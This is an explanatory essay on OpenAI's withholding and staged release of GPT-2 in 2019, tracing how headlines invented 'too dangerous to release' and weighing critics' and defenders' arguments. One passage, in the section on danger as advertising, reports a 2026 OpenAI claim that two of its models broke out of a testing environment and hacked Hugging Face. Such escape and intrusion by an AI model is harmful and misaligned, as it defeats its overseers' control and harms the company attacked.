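# GPT-2 and the phrase "too dangerous to release"

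## What OpenAI withheld in 2019 and how headlines described it

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI, then a non-profit research institute in San Francisco whose founders included Elon Musk, announced it on 14 February 2019. The institute published a small version and withheld the full one, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in stages over the year and the full model in November. Newspapers and technology sites summed up the February decision as "too dangerous to release". When an AI company warns about one of its own systems, critics still quote the phrase as the standard example of a warning that was hype.

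### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 continues a text that a user begins. It was not trained to hold a conversation or follow instructions, so anyone used to today's chatbots would find it awkward. At each step, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The software keeps only the most probable words, draws one of them at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Because of the random draw, the same opening gives a different continuation each time, and OpenAI chose by hand which continuations to show.

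*Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post in which OpenAI announced GPT-2, reports that the model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40GB of text from 8 million web pages. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size. To get pages of reasonable quality, the researchers used only those whose links on the forum site Reddit had earned at least three points from other users. GPT-2 directly scaled up the design of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times as many parameters and more than ten times as much training text.

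Making the model larger was enough to improve its results considerably. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7% without any training for the task. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a program can guess the last word of a passage, it scored 63%, while people score above 95%. It was well behind specialised systems at translation, summarising and answering questions.

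GPT-2's writing samples drew far more attention than its scores. The Next Web reprinted one that began with two sentences, typed by OpenAI's staff, about the theft of a train carriage carrying nuclear materials in Cincinnati. GPT-2 continued with a plausible news report that included the train's route, a statement from the Department of Energy and a quotation from a fictional US Energy Secretary.

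OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects that were common in its training text, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, and said it could do badly on technical or obscure ones. The model repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) reported similarly mixed results from trying the tool. Its reporter got a lot of "superficially coherent gibberish" and some text that looked copied from news sites, along with passages that were remarkably realistic.

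### What OpenAI held back, and in what words

On 14 February OpenAI withheld the training data, the training code, and the full model's weights. The weights are the file of learned parameters, and they matter most because anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Alteration was a practical concern, since OpenAI mentioned that with some further training on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write new ones for a chosen star rating and type of product. OpenAI did publish a technical paper, the code for generating text, and a smaller version of the model with about a twelfth of the parameters.

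OpenAI attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed four ways people might misuse such models: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People already did all of these things by hand, and OpenAI worried that the technology would make them cheaper. Nothing on the list involved a catastrophe or an AI system acting on its own. Just before this list, OpenAI gave four benefits it hoped for, from writing assistants to better speech recognition.

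OpenAI also presented the decision as tentative, calling it "an experiment" and writing that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers had the technical ability to reproduce the model and publish the result. It claimed only that withholding would mean fewer organisations could publish an equivalent at first, giving the field more time to discuss the implications. It said it would discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

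OpenAI described a second motive in the post besides its worry about fake news. It expected that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what not to publish, as researchers in biotechnology and computer security already had, and it wanted GPT-2 to serve as a case study. In its charter, written the year before, OpenAI had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It is hard to tell from the post how much each motive mattered, but the answer affects whether "too dangerous to release" is a fair description. A laboratory might hold back a model it thinks is probably harmless, as practice for later ones, and the phrase would describe that decision poorly.

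### The release in four steps

The February post gave no schedule for releasing anything larger. In a May update, OpenAI introduced the term "staged release", meaning that it would publish larger and larger versions with time between them to look for harm. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. OpenAI released four versions in all.

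| Release in 2019 | Parameters, first count | Parameters, corrected count | Share of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | 8% |
| 3 May | 345 million | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1,558 million | 100% |

The two columns of counts describe the same models but differ because OpenAI originally miscounted. In the notes to its *gpt-2* code repository, OpenAI attributes the original figures to "an error" in the paper and the early posts. Both sets are still used. In May 2019, the engineer Adam King made the "345M" model available through a public web page, which Digital Trends covered at the time. Later accounts call the same model 355M.

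In May OpenAI explained how it was deciding what to release. It judged the medium model's risk of misuse to be higher than the small model's but substantially lower than the full model's, and it believed that many other groups could already train something as capable. It also considered how easily people of varying skill could get coherent text from each size, how much human help the writing needed, and any evidence of use outside the laboratory. At the same time, it shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research. It also published about 250,000 output samples for each model and setting, along with a portion of the training text for comparison, to help people working on ways to detect machine-written text.

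In its six-month follow-up in August, OpenAI released the half-size model and said it expected to publish the full one within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the half-size version led it to reconsider. By then, four universities and institutes were studying the models. Cornell, for example, was studying how readily people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might use it. OpenAI released the full model in November. The Next Web reported that OpenAI also released software for detecting GPT-2's output at the same time.

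Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, has since described the whole process as incremental, "with lessons shared at each step". That is accurate for the year as a whole. But the headlines were written in February, when OpenAI had released only a small model, refused to release the full one, and promised to discuss the matter again in six months.

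### How the phrase arose

OpenAI's post does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", or even the word "dangerous". The phrase came from the press on the first day of coverage. Hern (2019) reported the news in the Guardian on 14 February under the headline "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". Wired called its story "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", according to a post by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton that Zeus News carries.

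The Guardian's headline qualified the claim with "may be". About a day later, at 12:45 on 15 February, the Independent published Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. It used nearly the same wording but dropped "may be" and presented the claim as a flat statement by OpenAI's staff. On the same day Nieman Lab (2019), which covers journalism, listed the story as "A new AI fake-news generator may be 'too dangerous to release'". The inner quotation marks presumably referred to the Guardian's headline, but a reader would naturally take the quoted words for OpenAI's own.

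Over the following week, headlines stated the claim more firmly. TechCrunch's headline of 17 February, which Bailey logged on the site Digital Scholarship, was "OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It's Considered Too Dangerous to Release". BGR (2019) wrote that day of a fake news generator that Musk's company was "too scared to make public". By 19 February the Lifeboat Foundation (2019) had shared a story titled "Scientists Developed an AI So Advanced They Say It's Too Dangerous to Release". The Hustle, a business newsletter, wrote "OpenAI says its new robo-writer is too dangerous for public release".

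Some headlines did not use the phrase. The Verge's *OpenAI's new multitalented AI writes, translates, and slanders* (2019) described what the model could do. The BBC's *Researchers create 'malicious' writing AI* (Lee, 2019) quoted a word that OpenAI had applied to people's uses of the technology, never to the model. In Slate on 22 February, Mak (2019) turned the phrase into a general question with the headline "When Is Technology Too Dangerous to Release to the Public?"

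The published quotations suggest that no one at OpenAI said "too dangerous to release" to a reporter. They are mild warnings about where the technology was heading. Jack Clark, the policy director, told MIT Technology Review that his colleagues had found it easy to generate "malicious-esque content". He thought the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda once it matured, which he expected to take a year or two, and added, "We're trying to get ahead of this." The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* describes the program in its opening sentence as "deemed too dangerous for public consumption", but it quotes Clark as saying that OpenAI was "not sounding the alarm", though two or three more years of progress might change that. David Luan, the vice president of engineering, spoke of what someone with malicious intent could do with the program.

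Cockburn's article is the telling case, because it attributes the phrase to the "creators" in the headline and again in the first sentence. Every quotation from OpenAI in the piece comes from the blog post, where the phrase does not appear. (Further down, readers could also learn that the best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, had reportedly taken ten attempts.)

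Someone may have used the words "too dangerous" in a conversation that was not quoted, which could explain why the Guardian and Wired used very similar wording on the same day. But a headline writer with room for a dozen words could also have come up with the phrase independently from a press release about a model withheld over "malicious applications".

Later writers mistook the paraphrase for a quotation. An essay from Arrowsmith Press says OpenAI told the technology press that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to make public", but those words come from Wired's headline. In April 2026, surprisetalk (2026) posted a link to Mak's article on the forum Hacker News under the title "OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release", and commenters treated it as another example in a long record of overselling. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell is among the few who checked the original statement.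 She called one such headline "overwrought" and compared it with what OpenAI had written about malicious applications.

### OpenAI's part in the coverage

The stories appeared together because OpenAI had arranged it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI emailed information to selected journalists, who agreed to publish nothing before a set time on 14 February. The email included the blog post's passage about releasing only a smaller version. Some of the press also got to use the model, including MIT Technology Review, which reported that OpenAI had let it test the tool. Researchers resented this because hardly any of them had seen the full version, and their complaint added to the wider accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity.

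Embargoes like this are routine, so this one is weak evidence of a plan to frighten anybody. Lipton thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the media rollout deliberately, but he also found it plausible that the staff were genuinely worried by what the model wrote. The Next Web's more specific criticism was that half of the email was about one new system and half was about the ethics of publishing AI systems in general, and journalists conflated the two. OpenAI's representatives said afterwards that they had been concerned about text generators as a class. They said they had withheld GPT-2 because they could not be sure it was safe, not because they knew it was dangerous.

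The distinction is real, and the post loosely drew it by referring to "large language models" in its sentence about deceptive and abusive language. But the post's first lines said OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse, so reporters had little reason to think those concerns didn't apply to GPT-2 itself.

The wording came from the press, but OpenAI was partly responsible for its meaning. By giving the risk of misuse as its reason for withholding material, OpenAI told the public that it considered publication too risky for the time being. The Guardian's headline, with its "may be", is a reasonable summary of that position. The versions in which the creators simply "say" that the model is too dangerous misrepresent OpenAI's uncertainty, which it took most trouble to state. They also leave out the kind of danger it had in mind. Someone who read only the headline, or the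 Guardian column that Lipton cites under the title "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse", would not have guessed that OpenAI's list consisted of fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam.

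## The critics' case that the warning was hype

Many of the people who objected to OpenAI's decision in February 2019 built language models themselves. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), who had helped develop some of the methods GPT-2 relied on, described a largely negative reaction among academics in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. He heard them object that GPT-2 was nothing special and did not belong in the news, and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it private except to generate hype. Other critics added that secrecy penalised honest researchers while anyone with money could rebuild the model. A later criticism was that talk of danger makes a product seem powerful to investors and gives governments a reason to write rules that suit the companies already in the lead. These criticisms do not depend on one another, and some are much better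 supported than others.

### A larger version of known work

Zachary Lipton set out the first objection most fully, in the post that Zeus News carries. He called GPT-2's results "interesting but not surprising" and expected that any of dozens of laboratories could have produced them within a month or two. In 2018 the research group AllenNLP had released a large language model called ELMo, and Google had released another called BERT. OpenAI then applied tools that were by then standard to a bigger model and a new collection of web pages, and got better results. The long-range coherence of GPT-2's text also had a precedent. A Google team had trained a similar network on piano pieces in December, and Lipton, who has a background in music, was surprised by how well the output held together.

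Lipton concluded that withholding GPT-2 made no sense, because he thought OpenAI had nothing that other people lacked. He had believed that machine-written deception was a real risk since 2015, when he trained networks to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he couldn't see how keeping this one model private would reduce that risk.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, criticized the quality of GPT-2's writing in an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). In OpenAI's best-known sample, the unicorns are named for their distinctive horn in one sentence and have four horns in the next. Zhang suspected that nonsense was harder to notice in a story about talking unicorns, and thought none of the published samples were good enough for a malicious person to use directly. A correction soon weakened part of this argument.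 Zhang had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples, and after Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's first author, pointed this out, Zhang added a note saying that the raw output was much closer to the hand-picked stories.

The claim about method is true, and OpenAI had said so itself. But a known method can still produce surprising results. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, agreed in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that the work contained no new algorithm, but doubted that a colleague reading the unicorn story a day before the announcement would have believed a machine wrote it. Howard also thought the academics who saw nothing new were missing the point, because every layperson Howard had spoken to was stunned.

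### Secrecy as a way to win headlines

Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of using its claims of danger as clickbait, according to Lipton. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the release a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*. The researcher Matt Gardner drew the same conclusion from the journalists' early access. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," Gardner wrote in a tweet quoted in The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*.

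Lowe did not share this view but explained how such a strategy would work. News outlets cover research more eagerly when they can tell a story about dangerous AI. A laboratory that withholds a model gives them that story, and the coverage makes the laboratory and its safety work look more important. OpenAI was a non-profit, so publicity could also bring in donations. Lowe knew many of the staff and believed they were sincere, but conceded that outsiders had only OpenAI's word for it.

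Lipton accused OpenAI of habitually using its blog to push immature work into public view, often by playing up the safety angle. He pointed to an earlier OpenAI finding, covered by the New York Times, that a program rewarded for the wrong thing learns to do the wrong thing. He thought this would surprise no one in the field.

In February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks without anything resembling a rigorous risk assessment, and that outsiders had no way to check it. That criticism of the February post is fair whatever OpenAI's motives were. The charge of deliberate hype is harder to establish, because the 2019 critics were inferring a motive from the resulting coverage, and a laboratory that was honestly worried but clumsy with the press would have got much the same headlines.

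### Whom the secrecy shut out

Howard estimated what it would cost to rebuild GPT-2. The earlier model, GPT, had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed that eighty processors could do the job in a month. Amazon rented out eight-processor servers for $7.34 an hour, or roughly $5,300 a month. Ten of them would cost around $50,000, which Howard doubled to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to house them for about $20,000.

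A price of $100,000 would deter small organisations but not the culprit Howard thought most likely, a foreign power already running disinformation campaigns. Howard also expected that defenders would need the same tools as the attackers to spot machine-written propaganda, and secrecy would leave most of them without those tools. But a delay of a couple of months would give people time to prepare, much as computer-security researchers warn of a flaw before publishing the details. Howard said "Those both sound like bad outcomes to me" and could not decide between the two.

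Anandkumar told a panel that included two OpenAI researchers that withholding the model would do little to stop malicious people, because the paper and blog post already explained how to reproduce it. She said the harm would instead be to students and to academics in marginalised communities, who had the least computing power.

In the letter in The Gradient, Zhang argued that secrecy is worthwhile for technologies that destroy things, such as nuclear weapons, because restricting access is all society can do about them. Technologies that deceive people, however, lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop has done little damage in thirty years because everyone knows. By this reasoning, OpenAI should have spread GPT-2 as widely as possible.

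The comparison works better for pictures than for text. Someone who knows about Photoshop can doubt a single striking photograph. Lowe worried about volume, because people form their views partly from how many others seem to share them, and a large number of ordinary comments gives a reader nothing in particular to doubt.

EFF was more concerned about the precedent. OpenAI had compared its decision to "responsible disclosure", the computer security practice of keeping a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. EFF replied that fake news has no manufacturer and no fix, and that responsible disclosure always ends in publication, whereas OpenAI had given no release date. It warned that if other private laboratories followed OpenAI's example, the field could come to resemble "an arms race between corporate giants". EFF wanted academics to have full access, and Zhang wanted a release date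 in the near future. OpenAI later partly met both demands by giving partner institutions access from May and publishing the full model in November, though it never released all of its training data.

### The replications

Two attempts to rebuild the full model tested the claim that anyone could do it. The first was by Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he described about 200 hours of work, mostly in April and May. Google lent him the specialised chips for free through a research programme, and he spent €600 to €800 of his own money on other computing. In June he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

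He then changed his mind and also discovered that his model was much worse than he had thought. The table shows the scores from Leahy's *Addendum*, which he produced with OpenAI's help. They measure perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
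| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He attributed the gap between the models to differences in his training set-up, and thought his model was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still kept it private, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because releasing it would undermine the case he was now making for restraint.

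The second attempt, by Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues, succeeded. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling. The team published a full-size model in *OpenGPT-2*, after OpenAI's half-size release in August and before its full release in November. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that other researchers had built to study fake news, and collected their own version of OpenAI's training text by following links from Reddit. Their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most of the standard tests. They estimated that the computing, which Google again provided, cost about $50,000, the same figure Howard had guessed in February for a single training run.

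The Brown University graduate students who replicated GPT-2 posted their model's weights online, arguing that plenty of other people could do the same and that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. According to Brown's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), interest in their training dataset surged after chatbots became popular.

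The critics were right that copying GPT-2 required neither a famous laboratory nor a fortune. But they underestimated the difficulty, since Leahy's failure shows that the published description left out important details. OpenAI had said that withholding the model would buy some time, not that copying it was impossible. About six months passed before a comparable copy was public, longer than the month or two Lipton had in mind.

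Persuasion may explain some of that delay. On Hacker News in 2026, the commenter yaroslavvb recalled training another large model with a colleague around that time and planning to release it as "a kind of GPT-2.5", until friends at OpenAI pushed them to keep it closed. By November, though, there was little left to protect by withholding GPT-2, because others had released larger models since August. OpenAI acknowledged this in its final post and explained that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

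### The phrase as a joke

Critics began mocking the warning within days. On 19 February 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, tweeted that every new human could generate fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies. He labelled the tweet as trolling. The warning became easier to mock as models improved. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, shared the researcher Andrej Karpathy's recipe for training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch for $20.

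The joke was common again by the spring of 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Within a day, the user surprisetalk had started the Hacker News thread about the old Slate article. One commenter asked for a compilation of "classic OpenAI moments", including GPT-2. Another briefly thought the headline was new and assumed that OpenAI was short of money and had returned to a publicity strategy of "stop me from shooting grandma". A third, with Mythos in mind, said that anyone hoping to sell to selected corporations would describe the product as too dangerous for everybody else. Several people disagreed, replying that the flood of machine-written text since 2019 had proved OpenAI right.

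On 9 June AbuAssar, another forum user, posted a December 2022 explainer titled "GPT-2: Too Dangerous To Release". The replies were harsher than before. "It was bullshit in 2019 it's bullshit now too," wrote one person, who thought the companies were seeking a legal monopoly. A more careful critic defended the caution of 2019, when nobody knew what fluent text generators would do, but called the warnings about Mythos a marketing gimmick.

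When somebody in the thread objected that GPT-2 and Mythos came from different companies, the reply was "Same people." That is partly right. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper with five others, and Jack Clark also left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Posts on X that month went further and said that Amodei had called GPT-2 too dangerous, but those words came from the press. His name on the paper is a reason to connect him with the decision, but not to attribute the press's words to him.

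### Danger as advertising

John Thickstun, an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell, turned the joke into a serious argument in the Guardian on 24 July 2026. That week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, OpenAI had said that two of its models broke out of a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had reported an intrusion the week before. Thickstun saw a pattern going back to GPT-2, in which OpenAI proclaims how dangerous AI is and "investors will hear how powerful it is" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI’s Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*). He also told DLN News (2026) that the disclosure suited a company that was preparing to go public and needed to raise money.

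Wilkins writes that OpenAI "insisted" that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and that the resulting hype secured a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. The first claim repeats the old misquotation. The only support for the second is that Microsoft invested in July 2019, five months after the headlines. Showing that the publicity caused the investment would require evidence of Microsoft's reasons, such as internal messages or testimony from the people who approved it, and neither Wilkins's summary nor Thickstun's quoted remarks provide any. Even proof that GPT-2 had impressed Microsoft would not show that the warning led to the investment, because the company could have been impressed by what the model did, which it could have learned from a paper with no warning.

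Thickstun's broader point, that alarming announcements can help a company raise money, doesn't depend on the Microsoft story. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, made the same case in October about Anthropic's extinction warnings in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He reasons that a technology able to end civilisation must also be able to handle office email. He allows that the risks may be real and says the warnings work as advertising whether or not anyone intends it. If so, the fact that a warning helps sell the product isn't evidence for or against its truth.

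A sincere warning is hard to tell from marketing. In the June thread on Hacker News, someone asked what a laboratory could say about danger that people would not take for marketing. One reply was that the company could delete its models and dissolve itself, at its own expense. OpenAI did far less than that in 2019. It had no language model on the market, so it lost little by withholding GPT-2 apart from the goodwill of other researchers.

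The charge about regulation is the newest and fits GPT-2 least well. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) argues that when AI companies call for rules, the public starts to suspect them of wanting laws that raise their rivals' costs. Jones thinks some dangers are real, including AI-built bioweapons, and fears that constant exaggeration will stop people from believing in them. His evidence for the exaggeration is uneven, because he says that none of a series of warnings has come true, but some of them are about years that have not arrived yet. The rules OpenAI mainly had in mind in 2019 were norms among researchers about what to publish. EFF and Anandkumar feared that such norms would favour rich laboratories over universities and students, an early form of the same suspicion, but neither accused OpenAI of seeking a law.

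## The defenders' case for the caution

Some of the people who defend OpenAI's 2019 decision helped make it. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark co-wrote the February post, and Brundage is listed first on the May update that introduced staged release. They are well placed to know what OpenAI intended, but they are also defending their own judgement. Other defenders, such as the student who answered The Gradient's open letter, had no part in the decision.

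### An experiment, announced as one

The simplest defence is that the joke misquotes OpenAI, which called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. On the day of the announcement, three of its policy staff took the same tone in episode 54 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (2019). Amanda Askell said that OpenAI didn't feel comfortable releasing the model and was explaining why, so that people who disagreed could at least follow the reasoning. Brundage pointed out that researchers had kept models and code to themselves before. He said OpenAI differed by giving misuse as its reason and announcing its decision openly to start a debate.

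Clark was less helpful to the defence. He compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most manufacturers "would not lead their press strategy with" the drip, he said, but OpenAI more or less had. It knew that journalists thought such flaws got too little coverage, and it hoped that telling them about one would lead to a better discussion.

A leaky mower is a modest danger, as are the harms listed in the post. But Clark's account shows that OpenAI chose to put the danger first when it spoke to the press. Critics who suspected a deliberate media strategy were right that there was one, even if its aim was debate and not publicity. OpenAI never claimed to be certain, so the joke is unfair on that point, but the coverage focused on danger partly because OpenAI had planned it that way.

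### What anyone knew in February 2019

The defenders also object to judging the decision by what people learned later. In early 2019 nobody had studied what would happen once anyone could produce fluent text in bulk. OpenAI could end a delay at any time, but it could not take back published weights if harm followed. A delay of a few months can therefore make sense even when harm is unlikely, as long as the delay has few downsides and somebody uses it to learn more.

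Jeremy Howard set out to give the case for releasing the model in a post the day after the announcement, but he ended up undecided. Specialists, including Howard, had been warning about this kind of misuse for a while, and few people took them seriously until OpenAI showed what the model could write. Showing samples first and publishing weights later gave people a reason to prepare and some time to do it. Howard was reluctant to promote a norm that accepted "zero-day" threats in AI, meaning threats that arrive before anyone has prepared a defence.

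The delay did have drawbacks. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown graduates who rebuilt the model, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Clark came to suspect that the policy had backfired. In issue 375 of the newsletter *Import AI*, in June 2024, he guessed that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong. He also estimated that the cost of training such a model had fallen from about $50,000 to about $250 in five years, too steep a drop for anyone to keep the technology scarce. The falling cost is a good argument against restricting GPT-2 permanently, but OpenAI had only asked for time.

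Clark's more damaging admission was that OpenAI had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. It had compared machine-written news with real news, which he thought had helped. So before the announcement, OpenAI could have reduced some of the uncertainty it cited. MIT Technology Review reported that by August, OpenAI's research partners had measured some threats that had been speculative in February. Because Clark was criticising a decision he had helped to make, his admissions are more believable than his defence of it on the day of the announcement.

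### Practice on a low-stakes model

Much of the case for withholding GPT-2 concerns later models. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, made this case in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to the magazine's own open letter. He expected somebody to put an equivalent model online within a few months whatever OpenAI did, but he still supported withholding GPT-2 because he thought researchers should work out their expectations and guidelines on a "good toy example" before they faced a model that could do serious damage. He also wanted universities' ethics boards, which mainly protect the people who take part in studies, to consider how others might misuse the results.

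Zelikman headed this part of his essay "Legislation Needs Hype". He would have favoured a fixed delay if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time. He didn't, so he preferred a flat refusal to publish, which he thought would move people more. He thereby conceded a good deal to the critics, who were complaining about the drama. Drama can also defeat the purpose of a rehearsal, because people who think a laboratory exaggerated a small danger to get their attention may ignore its warning about a large one.

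In August 2019 MIT Technology Review collected outside opinions on the staged release. Chip Huyen, a deep-learning engineer at Nvidia, doubted that staging had been "particularly useful in this case", because the work was so easy to copy, but thought it might set a precedent that led people to consider staged release. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, which had OpenAI as a member, called it "a useful experiment" that had shown researchers how many details they needed to get right. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

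The precedent seems to have had some early effect. Etzioni's institute staged the release of its own model, Grover, and OpenAI's August report cited both the institute and the AI company Hugging Face for staggered releases, according to VentureBeat. These releases show that Huyen's hope was reasonable, but not that GPT-2 caused them or that the practice lasted.

A rehearsal on a fairly harmless model will also probably end with nothing happening. People who knew it was a rehearsal can call that a success, but the rest remember a false alarm because most people had heard about GPT-2 from headlines that left the rehearsal out.

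### Fake support in bulk

Zelikman thought the danger was more than hypothetical. He doubted that GPT-2 would break the internet but thought the model could make it "a much worse place". He worried most about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Paying people to write fake comments is slow and expensive, and copying one comment thousands of times is easy to detect. The fake comments sent to the US telecoms regulator in favour of ending net neutrality were identifiable because nearly all of them followed the same format. With GPT-2, a campaign could produce large numbers of varied comments.

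This answers the objection that GPT-2's writing was too incoherent to be useful. A two-sentence comment has little room for contradictions. Zelikman argued that even a fake news story doesn't have to be consistent or convincing, because it only needs to roughly repeat the claim in its headline.

He also replied to Hugh Zhang's argument that the public would learn to distrust text as it had learned to distrust photographs. He argued that people use pictures mostly to support what someone has told them in words, so they can't become suspicious of words in general without changing how they communicate. Websites could verify every user's identity, but that would end anonymity, and Twitter had verified only about 0.1% of its accounts. People could listen only to those they already trusted, but that would make echo chambers permanent. They could also write longer and more complicated posts, but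 that would work only until models could write them too.

Clark's own verdict is close to the defenders' claim that this worry was early rather than wrong. He wrote in 2024 that people had since misused AI in all the ways OpenAI listed, though mostly with far better models released much later. He blamed the bad timing on his team having asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology. Few groups had that much skill, and misuse spread only once the tools became very easy to use.

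Calling the forecast "early" concedes a lot, because OpenAI used it to justify withholding a particular model in a particular month. A forecast that comes true years later with other models gives that decision little support. Clark drew the same conclusion, calling it "a big problem" when people use imagined future risks to justify present policies.

### OpenAI's account in 2025 and Brundage's reply

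In March 2025 OpenAI appeared to side with its old critics in a statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person. In the statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. Developers who expect a jump can prepare only by practising, which means treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI said it had done this with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, in which developers make the next system safe by releasing the current one and learning from its use, an approach it called "iterative deployment".

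Brundage replied on X that OpenAI was rewriting history. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, he asked what part of the GPT-2 release had depended on expecting a sudden jump and answered, "None of it." He called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution. He was most troubled by the rule he saw behind the new account, "where concerns are alarmist and you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on them, and otherwise you "just keep shipping". He thought this a very dangerous attitude to advanced AI.

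Neither side was neutral. Brundage was defending his own work against a former employer. He had left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, and Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. OpenAI was by then selling access to its models, so it had a commercial interest in the theory that releasing them makes the world safer.

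Brundage's statements from 2019 support his 2025 account of what he believed at the time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded on the day of the release, he criticised the view that AI would not matter much "until it suddenly is a huge deal", and said the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world".

But OpenAI was right that GPT-2 was partly practice for AGI. In August 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that if researchers succeeded in building AGI, they would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. This doesn't directly contradict Brundage, because people can rehearse for gradual change as well as for a sudden jump. But it does mean that OpenAI's version distorted something true, whereas Brundage's "None of it" might suggest that the company had made it all up.

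His claim of complete continuity is weaker. OpenAI did not announce a staged release until May 2019. In November it said it was continuing with its "original staged release plan", but the February post contains no such plan. The staff may have had one in mind, but the public saw a refusal that became a staged release three months later, and only the later policy closely resembles iterative deployment.

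OpenAI seems to have reworded the disputed passage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted it as describing "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". Fortune's article of 7 March has "outsized caution", as does OpenAI's page today. The page also says that OpenAI "initially" didn't release GPT-2, but Mowshowitz's quotation lacks that word. Other sentences he quoted differ slightly too, so he probably copied an earlier version or a draft. OpenAI's page doesn't note any change. The newer wording is a little more favourable to the 2019 team, because it presents the caution as a source of "safety lessons" and acknowledges that the model was later released. Both versions still attribute the caution to the expectation of a sudden jump, an explanation Brundage rejected.

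Others criticised the new policy itself. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when each system differs only slightly from the last, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would change so gradually. The psychologist Gary Marcus dismissed OpenAI's 2025 statement, which argued for releasing models, as "marketing" and "a way to hype AGI", a charge OpenAI had also faced in 2019 for withholding GPT-2.

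### The risk of learning the wrong lesson

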